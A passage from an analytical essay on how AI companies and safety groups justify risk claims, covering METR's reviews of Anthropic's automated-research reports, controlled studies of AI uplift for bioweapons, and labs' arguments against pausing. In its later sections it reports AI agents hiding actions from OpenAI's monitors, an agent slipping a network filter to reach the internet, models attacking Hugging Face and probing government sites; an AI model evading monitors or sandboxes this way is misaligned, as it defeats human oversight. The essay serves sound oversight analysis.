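One answer in sixteen hardly affects the estimate of risk, but it changes how the result reads. "None of the participants" sounds like a unanimous judgement, while the staff's first answers split eleven to five. A reader who saw that split would have known that the question was either close or confusing.

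Motivated reasoning could explain all of these choices, but so could writing the survey in a hurry. Anthropic doesn't seem to have been trying to deceive its reviewer, since METR knew about the wording and the missing answer only because Anthropic told it.

### METR's verdict and its terms

METR graded each of its objections as minor, significant or critical, where a critical one would make it disagree with the report's conclusion. It found several significant issues and no critical ones. METR wrote in the summary of its original review that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's published evidence.

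Outside evidence eventually persuaded METR to agree that the risk was very low. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

Anthropic was therefore probably right, but that doesn't make its argument sound. The months of uneventful public use came after the model's release, so nobody could have relied on them when Anthropic wrote its report. If a company releases a model on weak evidence and nothing goes wrong, the outcome is some evidence about that model but very little evidence about whether the next decision will be sound.

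METR thought step 2 was probably correct, but it also wanted evidence comparing AI research with other fields. Anthropic chose AI research as its early warning because it understood that field best. That makes AI research convenient to measure, but it doesn't show that AI research will be automated before, say, work on biological weapons.

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, but a reviewer who knows a veto is possible may soften criticism in advance. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, which offered some protection because people would have noticed if the review never appeared. The published text is also unflattering enough to suggest that METR didn't soften it much.

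METR published two versions and recommends that readers use the original, which covers the report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version assumes two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The first would state that one respondent never directly answered the question. The second would restore the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements to scaffolding. Omitting it made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. Neither correction addresses the 50 per cent problem, which would need a new survey.

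### The August report

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026 and covered its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which staff were already using heavily. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. Anthropic raised its risk rating for automated research from "very low" to "low".

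Anthropic also had a new test, CoBench. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic has already solved internally. The company left out problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could reliably handle. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

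This improves on a survey whose lowest answer was "below 50 per cent", because a model can clearly fail to reach 85 per cent and readers can compare scores across reports. But Anthropic chose both the problems and the threshold. It had also set a threshold of 0.6 on the earlier test, and when Opus 4.6 passed it, the company relied on the survey instead.

The August report also covered other fields, which partly meets METR's request about step 2, but the evidence was limited. For robotics, Anthropic interviewed one person, who estimated that AI had sped up research by 10 per cent.

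Mowshowitz noticed that a substantial number of Anthropic's engineers now thought AI might be able to replace junior employees within several months. In February, the company had relied on its staff rejecting nearly the same claim. By August, it relied instead on whether AI could replace all its researchers, which is harder, and whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. Switching to a harder test just as its models approach the easier one invites suspicion, but there is a decent reason for the change. A doubling of pace is closer to what Anthropic fears, and METR had complained that the February argument ignored acceleration short of full automation. Anthropic's rules also already included a version of the doubling test by February, and the company treats a doubling as an early warning, not proof that the danger has arrived.

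*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

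"Not yet by a factor of 2" is true whether the figure is 1.1 or 1.97, so it conceals how close the company was to its threshold, just as "below 50 per cent" concealed what its staff believed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This is the mildest form of selective technical framing, since Anthropic reported its best estimate accurately but left out the uncertainty that mattered most.

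In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra's stronger view that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

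METR had much better access for its November work, including internal training data and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Anthropic's staff were still answering informal polls, this time with emoji reactions on Slack, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

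Better access didn't give the public more to check. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In the spring, Anthropic had held a veto and removed nothing. In October it still held a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and again it made no redactions. For the November work, METR could at least say where redactions affected its conclusions.

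Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to develop AI faster. That concern is reasonable for a company worried about the pace of AI, though withholding the details would also help a company that wants to stay ahead. Readers have to trust METR on whether the redacted evidence supports its conclusions.

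Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed figures that the public could follow over time: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how laboratories divide their computing power. METR had asked in May for indicators that would show a change earlier than a survey could.

### Other companies' evaluation reports

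Other AI companies have also published conclusions stronger than their evidence. About a year before METR's review, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that graded AI companies on safety, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He found that the companies published test results and declared their models safe enough, but usually didn't explain how the results led to that conclusion.

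Stein-Perlman's examples mostly concern biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that it fell just short of the company's threshold for high risk and didn't say what result would have crossed it. Google DeepMind reported multiple-choice scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic listed thresholds for some of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its decision depended on. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies weren't getting the best performance out of their models during testing, which would make the models look weaker than they were.

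His analysis shows that the published reasoning was incomplete, not that the models were dangerous. The companies may have had better arguments in private, and Anthropic left useful evidence out of its report but gave it to METR. Some details of biology tests could help an attacker, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from learning what score would have changed a company's mind.

Researchers have proposed reporting standards to close this gap. McCaslin and colleagues published one, STREAM, in 2025, beginning with tests for chemical and biological weapons. Developers who follow it describe what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. A survey can satisfy much of this and still be weak, but developers are more likely to notice that "below 50 per cent" doesn't support "very low" if they have to explain how they got from one to the other.

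In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer and colleagues call for similar disclosures about auditors. An audit card would record who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access they had, what protected their independence, and who reviewed their work. Most of the existing evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined left out important context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest or level of access. METR's May review does better. Its appendix gives the dates on which the two organisations exchanged drafts and discloses the nondisclosure agreement and the veto.

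## Open-weight models and bioweapons: a chain of citations

Organisations worried about AI safety, like AI companies, have published conclusions that go beyond their evidence. In 2023 several of them argued for restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly because terrorists might use them to make biological weapons. They had a sensible reason to treat these models differently. A company can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have copied. Users can also retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

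It was much less clear whether any model gave terrorists real help, and policy papers tended to answer that question by citing other papers. In late 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who feared a ban on open models, followed one paper's citations to see what evidence, if any, they led to.

### Following the footnotes

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, concluded that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, partly because they could help with biological weapons. 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk they could find in the paper.

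1a3orn wanted evidence on whether a model gives people information they couldn't easily get from a search engine or a textbook, and on whether a lack of information is what stops people from making bioweapons. If the main obstacle is materials or laboratory skill, a model that supplies information removes little of the difficulty.

Several citations led to statements by AI companies. Anthropic had written in a blog post that experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models for biological risk. It judged that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious user slightly compared with internet access alone, and that this effect would probably be large in two or three years. Internet access alone is the right baseline, but Anthropic published no data, so readers couldn't tell how it had measured the effect or whether the experts had spent any time searching without a model. The policy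 paper also cited a news report of testimony to Congress in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated this judgement. A reader could easily count the blog post and the testimony as two pieces of evidence.

Only two of the cited works looked like research on the central question. One was an overview of how AI might aid biological misuse, whose author ran no experiments and called the risks "still largely speculative". The other, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, described a classroom exercise. Three groups of students with no graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and no group attempted the task without a chatbot. The chatbots named possible pathogens and outlined ways to obtain them.

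The overview also cited this exercise, as did the Center for AI Safety's survey of catastrophic risks and a statement by the biosecurity group Helena, which the policy paper cited too. Someone who read all four documents would meet the same claim four times and might reasonably assume that several teams had confirmed it, when one team had run one exercise. The policy paper did word its claim cautiously, saying that capable models "could" do this, but readers expect a footnoted source to establish more than a possibility.

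### Why the missing group matters

Suppose ten students use a chatbot and six of them find dangerous information. What this shows depends on how ten similar students would do with a search engine:

- If six of them also succeed, the chatbot added nothing.
- If one succeeds, the chatbot helped a great deal.
- If eight succeed, the chatbot got in the way.

The classroom exercise would have produced the same result, six out of ten, in all three cases, so it gives almost no evidence about which case is true. Researchers call the students with the search engine a control group, and they assign people to groups at random so that the stronger students don't all end up together. The reported result, that people can get alarming information out of a chatbot, was to be expected because much of that information was already online.

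While 1a3orn was writing, Gopal and colleagues (2023), who included some of the same researchers, published a second study. It examined whether the open release of future models would let many people obtain pandemic viruses. The researchers asked people with some training in biology to plan how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, using two copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The original usually refused, but the copy that the researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information.

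This study showed that a model answers more questions without safeguards than with them, but it needed to test whether the model's answers were better than a search engine's. The researchers noted that published sources contained enough information to work out several routes. When participants missed something important, the researchers questioned the model to see whether it could have supplied the answer, but getting that answer is much easier for someone who already knows what to ask. They also reported that participants lost considerable time to facts and references the model had made up.

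1a3orn's most damaging observation was that nothing in the chain, apart from Anthropic's unpublished tests, could have led to the conclusion that open models were fine. An experiment that would have the same result whether or not its conclusion is true is a demonstration rather than a test. Advocates often use demonstrations, which is acceptable unless someone cites one as a finding.

### The replies

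One of the second study's authors, speaking personally, agreed that a search-engine group would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had discussed including one beforehand but decided against it. The author also agreed that the study did not show current open models to be significantly increasing the risk from non-experts. But the main claim was about future models, which would know more and make up less, and the author thought that claim still stood.

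1a3orn had objected that an argument about future models doesn't need an experiment on Llama 2. The author found this reasonable too, but thought the point would have been less clear to policymakers without the experiment. With this candid answer, the author came close to describing the experiment as advocacy, meant to convey something the researchers already believed. They could have said so in the paper, but instead they wrote in the summary that their results suggested that releasing advanced models would spread enough knowledge to acquire pandemic agents. The results could not suggest that, because they were about a model that nobody had compared with Google.

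The author's arguments were better than the experiment. One was that a beginner in a laboratory mostly needs someone to ask when a procedure goes wrong, and a model can answer those questions in a way that a search engine can't. The author also asked whether people who were sure that models would not help terrorists would bet that models would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years, and argued that anyone who wouldn't should explain why weapons are different. Finally, the author pointed out that 1a3orn had been inconsistent in weighing the cancer cures that future models might bring against the dangers of present ones, and in using anthrax as the example of an attack when the study was concerned with diseases that spread from person to person.

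1a3orn accepted the criticism about forecasting but had a good reply to the point about tutoring. Most of a beginner's questions are harmless on their own, so a closed model would answer them too, and restricting open models would achieve little.

An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit behind much of this research, pointed out that people in the field hold some evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn accepted this, but thought that an organisation asking for laws based on secret evidence must be especially careful with the reasoning it publishes, and should pay people who disagree with it to check its work. That seems right, because even if secrecy justifies withholding details of a pathogen, it doesn't explain why a study would leave out a control group.

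The audit had weaknesses too. 1a3orn described the policy paper as a case for banning powerful open models, but the paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn later admitted paying too little attention to that distinction. The second study proposed making developers liable for catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance for it. 1a3orn considered this a ban in practice, which is an argument about the proposal's effects rather than its terms. 1a3orn had also justified choosing the policy paper by citing praise from four people in AI policy, and a commenter noticed that all four were its co-authors. Still, one of them called the criticism of the biological evidence valid.

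### The shared funder

1a3orn also noticed that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the effective altruism movement, had funded much of the chain. By 1a3orn's count, it had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, half a million dollars to Helena, $77,000 to the overview's author, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn offered two explanations. Perhaps the foundation had sincerely wanted to know the answer and its researchers had forgotten to include a control group, or perhaps it had paid for work that looked scientific enough to cite.

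Nobody in the discussion disputed the grants, and the SecureBio employee volunteered that Open Philanthropy paid for their work. But most of the money went to whole organisations that do many other things. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had written the paper that 1a3orn said had been unjustly ignored. That paper argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. A researcher who had spent a year and a half at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could recall only one project that the foundation had requested.

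Later grants also fit badly with the idea that the foundation was paying for alarming findings. The research organisation RAND published a reassuring study in 2024. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) lists Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, among the donors that funded the team's work at RAND. This doesn't show who paid for the 2024 study, but it does show that the foundation still funded work at RAND after that study came out.

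The funding was real, but it doesn't show that anyone ordered a conclusion. A foundation worried about pandemics will tend to fund people who share the worry, and those people may see no need for a control group when the answer seems obvious to them. That would be enough to produce a funding effect, the tendency of studies to favour their funders. A reader can see what was wrong with the experiments without knowing about the grants.

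### Trials with a control group

RAND was already running the missing comparison during this argument. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 64 times in 100. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, reports that OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 100 people and found at most a mild, non-significant improvement from GPT-4. Both studies were too small to exclude a modest effect, but their results did not support the idea that the models of 2023 were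 dangerous in this way.

By 2026 the evidence had changed for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology on eight sets of difficult problems, with or without language models. Many of the researchers came from SecureBio, and this time they included an internet-only group. People with models did better on seven of the eight sets, and they outscored experts who worked without models on three of the four sets with expert scores.

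Zhang and colleagues summarised this by writing that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and the review article repeated the phrase. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is about three and a half times:

- Odds without a model: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053
- Odds with a model: 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22
- Accuracy with a model: 0.22 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 18 per cent

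The slip doesn't change the conclusion, because the improvement is large either way, but it shows how easily loose wording in a summary spreads into the literature.

In the eighth set, everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. People without models scored 0.58 and people with them scored 0.53, which is no real difference. This suggests, but only weakly, that much of a model's value lies in finding the right information, as 1a3orn supposed in the first question. The evidence is weak because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models had refused to help.

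Doing laboratory work takes much more than answering questions. To test whether models could help with it, the research group Active Site put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of them had the internet and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Nobody taught them how to do the five tasks, which together modelled the work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

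Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. People with models got further on most of the intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

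Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* treats the trial's result as grounds for some confidence that the models had no large effect. The trial can support little more than that. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish, and fewer than 7 per cent did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. These two probably did not hope for the same result, and the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

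SecureBio and RAND have since reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. One task required people to choose materials and a method on the computer before starting the lab work. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 finished the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that only 29 of the 56 used a combination that could have worked, which makes the success rate at the bench 41 per cent instead of 21. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made the same mistakes.

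This is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as permanent, but it isn't evidence that a 2026 model would get more novices through the whole sequence, because nobody in the trial used one. The 29 may also have been the more careful participants, who would have done better in the lab anyway.

The largest of these studies shows most clearly why a control group matters. Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, collected plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from 527 non-experts. In biology, graders rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19 per cent of the plans made with its help, well above the team's warning level of 10 per cent. But the team found no material uplift in biology when it compared these plans with those of people who had only the internet.

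They had set a demanding test for "material". The model had to improve plans by a significant and sizeable amount both for people starting from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan. A model that helped only one of these groups would pass as safe. Amazon has an interest in such a rule, but its model still did not pass as safe for radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards and tested again.

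Developers can also omit the comparison their conclusion requires. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a 20-person trial of whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That is a fair way to measure the danger one more release would add. But Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, and showing that would require a control group with neither model. Even with such a group, a non-significant result from 20 people would be weak evidence of no effect. The 2023 classroom exercise had the same flaw, but here the flaw favours releasing a model.

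### How the warning looks in 2026

AI companies have become more worried, though they admit they are unsure. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with stricter protections but said it was not sure how test results translated into real-world help. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about skilled people than about novices.

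SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) now argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that novices are less harmless than people assume, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They may be right, but this is expert judgement, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and it is hard to reconcile with a trial in which about 94 per cent of novices failed. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases Anthropic reported in September, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. The cases don't show how much Claude helped, but they support the original reason for treating open models differently, because Anthropic could see the conversations and block them, and nobody can do that for a model running on a stranger's computer.

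The 2023 warning was unsupported when it was made. Most of its authors say they did not mean it as a claim about that year's models, and the controlled studies that followed did not support such a claim. As a forecast, it was early about computer-based work, where novices now get a great deal of help, and it remains unproven for laboratory work. Anthropic's guess that the effect would be large in two or three years has been about as accurate. Anyone could have made the forecast honestly in 2023 by arguing that models were improving quickly and that a patient tutor is more useful than a search engine, without the experiments cited for it, which added only the appearance of proof.

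Even solid proof that AI models help people make bioweapons wouldn't settle whether to restrict open models in particular. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues mostly used closed models with safeguards, and about 90 per cent showed no sign of trouble getting past them. The most useful next step would be to repeat the Active Site trial with current models. The original cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), less than the $2.9 million spent on one leading biology benchmark. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

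## The argument that a lab must keep going because its rivals will

A lab could accept every warning about bioweapons or automated research and still refuse to stop, arguing that if a careful lab stops, less careful ones will take the lead and everyone will be less safe. This is the most important appeal to necessity in AI because it can justify almost any risk, as long as someone else would take a bigger one.

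This argument is not always an excuse. A lab with one of the strongest models can study how such models fail, competitors may copy its safeguards, and governments ask its staff for advice. If it stopped for a year, it would lose much of this influence, and its customers and best researchers might move to a less cautious company. Someone else would still build the dangerous model, perhaps a few months later, and would be less prepared.

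The argument needs four premises:

1. Rivals will not stop if the careful laboratory does.
2. Being in the lead gives a laboratory real influence over how safely AI develops.
3. The laboratory making the argument is safer than the ones that would overtake it.
4. The laboratories, or their governments, cannot agree to stop together.

The best evidence about whether rivals would stop is what they do after one laboratory stops. This evidence is scarce because it can't exist until one does. Public statements are a poor substitute, since a company may say it will continue even if it would stop once others did.

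A lab could show that its lead matters by pointing to safeguards that competitors copied from it or rules it helped to write. It should also say how long a pause it is arguing against. A lab that is six months ahead and stops for two weeks is still more than five months ahead, so a good argument against a year-long pause may not hold for a two-week one.

A laboratory's opinion that it is the safest is weak evidence, because its competitors probably think the same of themselves. Incident records and outside tests are better evidence, and in 2026 they made no laboratory look good. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that every major AI laboratory had reported recent cyber incidents. In October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed a flaw that OpenAI's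 agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw, but the two groups had not verified the fix.

A lab that says rivals can't agree to pause should be able to say whom it asked and what they refused. It should also say whether the labs could check on one another, because a pause is worth little if one of them can train a model in secret.

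### How two labs can trap each other

Suppose that Lab A and Lab B care only about avoiding a catastrophe, and that each thinks it is the more careful of the two. The table gives each lab's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, using invented numbers.

| | Lab B stops | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A stops** | A's estimate: 2%; B's estimate: 2% | A's estimate: 15%; B's estimate: 8% |
| **Lab A continues** | A's estimate: 8%; B's estimate: 15% | A's estimate: 10%; B's estimate: 10% |

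Lab A thinks that if Lab B continues, stopping would raise the risk from 10 per cent to 15, because it would leave the field to a careless rival. Lab A therefore continues, and Lab B reasons the same way about Lab A. By its own figures, each lab is right that it has to continue, but only because the other is continuing for the same reason. If either lab expected the other to stop, it would stop too, since that would cut the risk from 8 per cent to 2. Both labs think the best outcome is for both to stop, but because both continue, the risk by their own estimates is 10 per cent instead of 2.

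Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side would choose the better outcome if it were sure that the other would too.

The labs cannot both be right about which of them is more careful. Suppose Lab A is, and its figures are therefore correct. Lab B would then reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 8 by stopping alone, after which Lab A should stop as well. The trap therefore depends on Lab B overrating itself. Both labs' claims could be true if a lone leader is more dangerous whoever it is, perhaps because nobody else is close enough to the frontier to notice its mistakes. But then neither lab can defend itself by saying that it is the careful one.

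Real laboratories also want to win. Suppose Lab A would accept seven extra percentage points of risk to have the lead to itself. If Lab B stops, Lab A can stop too and face a risk of 2 per cent, or continue and face a risk of 8 per cent. Because it values the lead at seven points, it treats the 8 per cent as 1 per cent and continues. If Lab A had said it was continuing only because of Lab B, that would have been false, but outsiders couldn't have found this out while Lab B was still training models. It is therefore worth asking any laboratory that makes this argument whether it would stop if its rivals did, and what it has done to get them to stop.

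### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote down

Company safety policies once normally included a promise to stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes a shared commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company can put protections in place.

OpenAI made such a promise, with an exception. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version dated 15 April 2025, has a danger level called "Critical". If a model reaches it, the company must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. But under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI says it could adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It could then make the adjustment only if it:

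- judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- acknowledged the adjustment publicly;
- kept its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shared information to prove it.

This is more careful than the usual necessity appeal, because it depends on something a rival has already done and OpenAI has to disclose when it uses it. The condition about overall risk is the weakest of the three. Once one company has released a dangerous system, each further release may add only a little danger, so every company that follows could meet the condition. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival keeps OpenAI's protections from falling to the rival's level, but it lets the least careful company decide roughly how careful OpenAI has to be. If the rival's protections rated 3 out of 10, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 4 and still comply.

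Under another passage in the framework, OpenAI can take rivals' behaviour into account without meeting any of these conditions. When its internal advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from dangerous models that other companies have already released. If the group approved weaker safeguards on this basis, it might never have to announce an adjustment, because the safeguards would still formally count as "sufficient".

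Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, it had promised not to train or release models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards, and to pause if it could not provide them. In withdrawing that promise in version 3, Anthropic used a nearly pure form of the necessity appeal, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without them.

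Version 3 still allows Anthropic to pause, but its commitments now depend on its position in the race. If it has a significant lead, it will delay a dangerous model until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe enough. If competitors have strong protections, it plans to at least match them. The policy's chart of commitments leaves out the case in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has weaker protections. Anthropic would presumably continue in that case, which is the one the necessity appeal is about and may well be the most common.

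Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead and whether its argument for safety is strong. It has a reason to underrate its lead, because a lead would oblige it to slow down. The policy includes one check on this. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the danger rivals already create.

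Anthropic was open about this. Version 3 separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which amounts to admitting that its own precautions may fall short of what it thinks safety requires. It is also fair to say that a promise nobody expects a company to keep gives false comfort.

Still, the explanation leaves out a benefit of the old promise. In the example of the two labs, each continues because it has no assurance that the other will stop, and a written promise to stop provides some. Anthropic could have promised to stop if its main rivals verifiably stopped too, which would have removed the danger of stopping alone. Its plan to match well-protected competitors and a June blog post in which the company called for a global pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), are partial steps toward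 such a promise.

### OpenAI stops twice

Less than six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two main reasons: the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and a forthcoming model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI had said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

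OpenAI paused only some of its work, less than the headlines suggested. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and a significant number of Astra jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It did report that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it watches. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for this. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said it would release the model with stronger safeguards.

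The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October.

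Customers barely noticed the pause, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI also benefited from the delay. Reuters reports that the company set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments, and that they found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use.

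Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not stop when OpenAI did. Four days before the August announcement, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. It was claiming that continuing was safe, whereas a necessity appeal would claim that stopping was dangerous. The Beijing newspaper adds that, after Anthropic's own models had reached outside systems during tests, the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. If that is true, the two companies acted more alike than their announcements suggested.

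By September, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. Altman backed him and promised to admit independent evaluators, to match a promise by Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). One would expect such a reply if the labs were in an assurance game, though a lab gives up much less by promising to admit evaluators than by promising to stop.

The pauses refute the claim that a leading laboratory cannot stop at all. OpenAI stopped twice in about two months and still prepared Astra for release. Its executives had cited the release schedule to employees worried about security, but it turned out that the schedule could be delayed.

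A written promise may have helped bring about OpenAI's pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level. The company could have tried to use its exception for rivals, but its August announcement doesn't mention that exception. The attack on Hugging Face might have been reason enough to pause without any promise, so the pause is only modest evidence that Anthropic gave up something valuable.

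Pauses of a few weeks are much weaker evidence about the effects of a year-long pause, which is what defenders of this argument mostly fear. Customers and investors have little time to leave in two weeks. Researchers may even prefer a company that pauses. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. A lab that counts only the losses from pausing overlooks the researchers it might lose by continuing.

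It is also unclear whether OpenAI's example influenced anyone. Amodei called for a slowdown after the August pause, but also after a summer of incidents at both companies, which could explain his call just as well.

The US government was less willing. After OpenAI's second pause, President Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. A large lead is a strange reason to refuse a short pause, since the side that is far ahead risks the least by pausing. Yet *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in the same week Trump had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. Sharing information is a much smaller commitment than stopping, but the agreement is evidence that the two governments can agree on something.

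### Would an agreement be legal?

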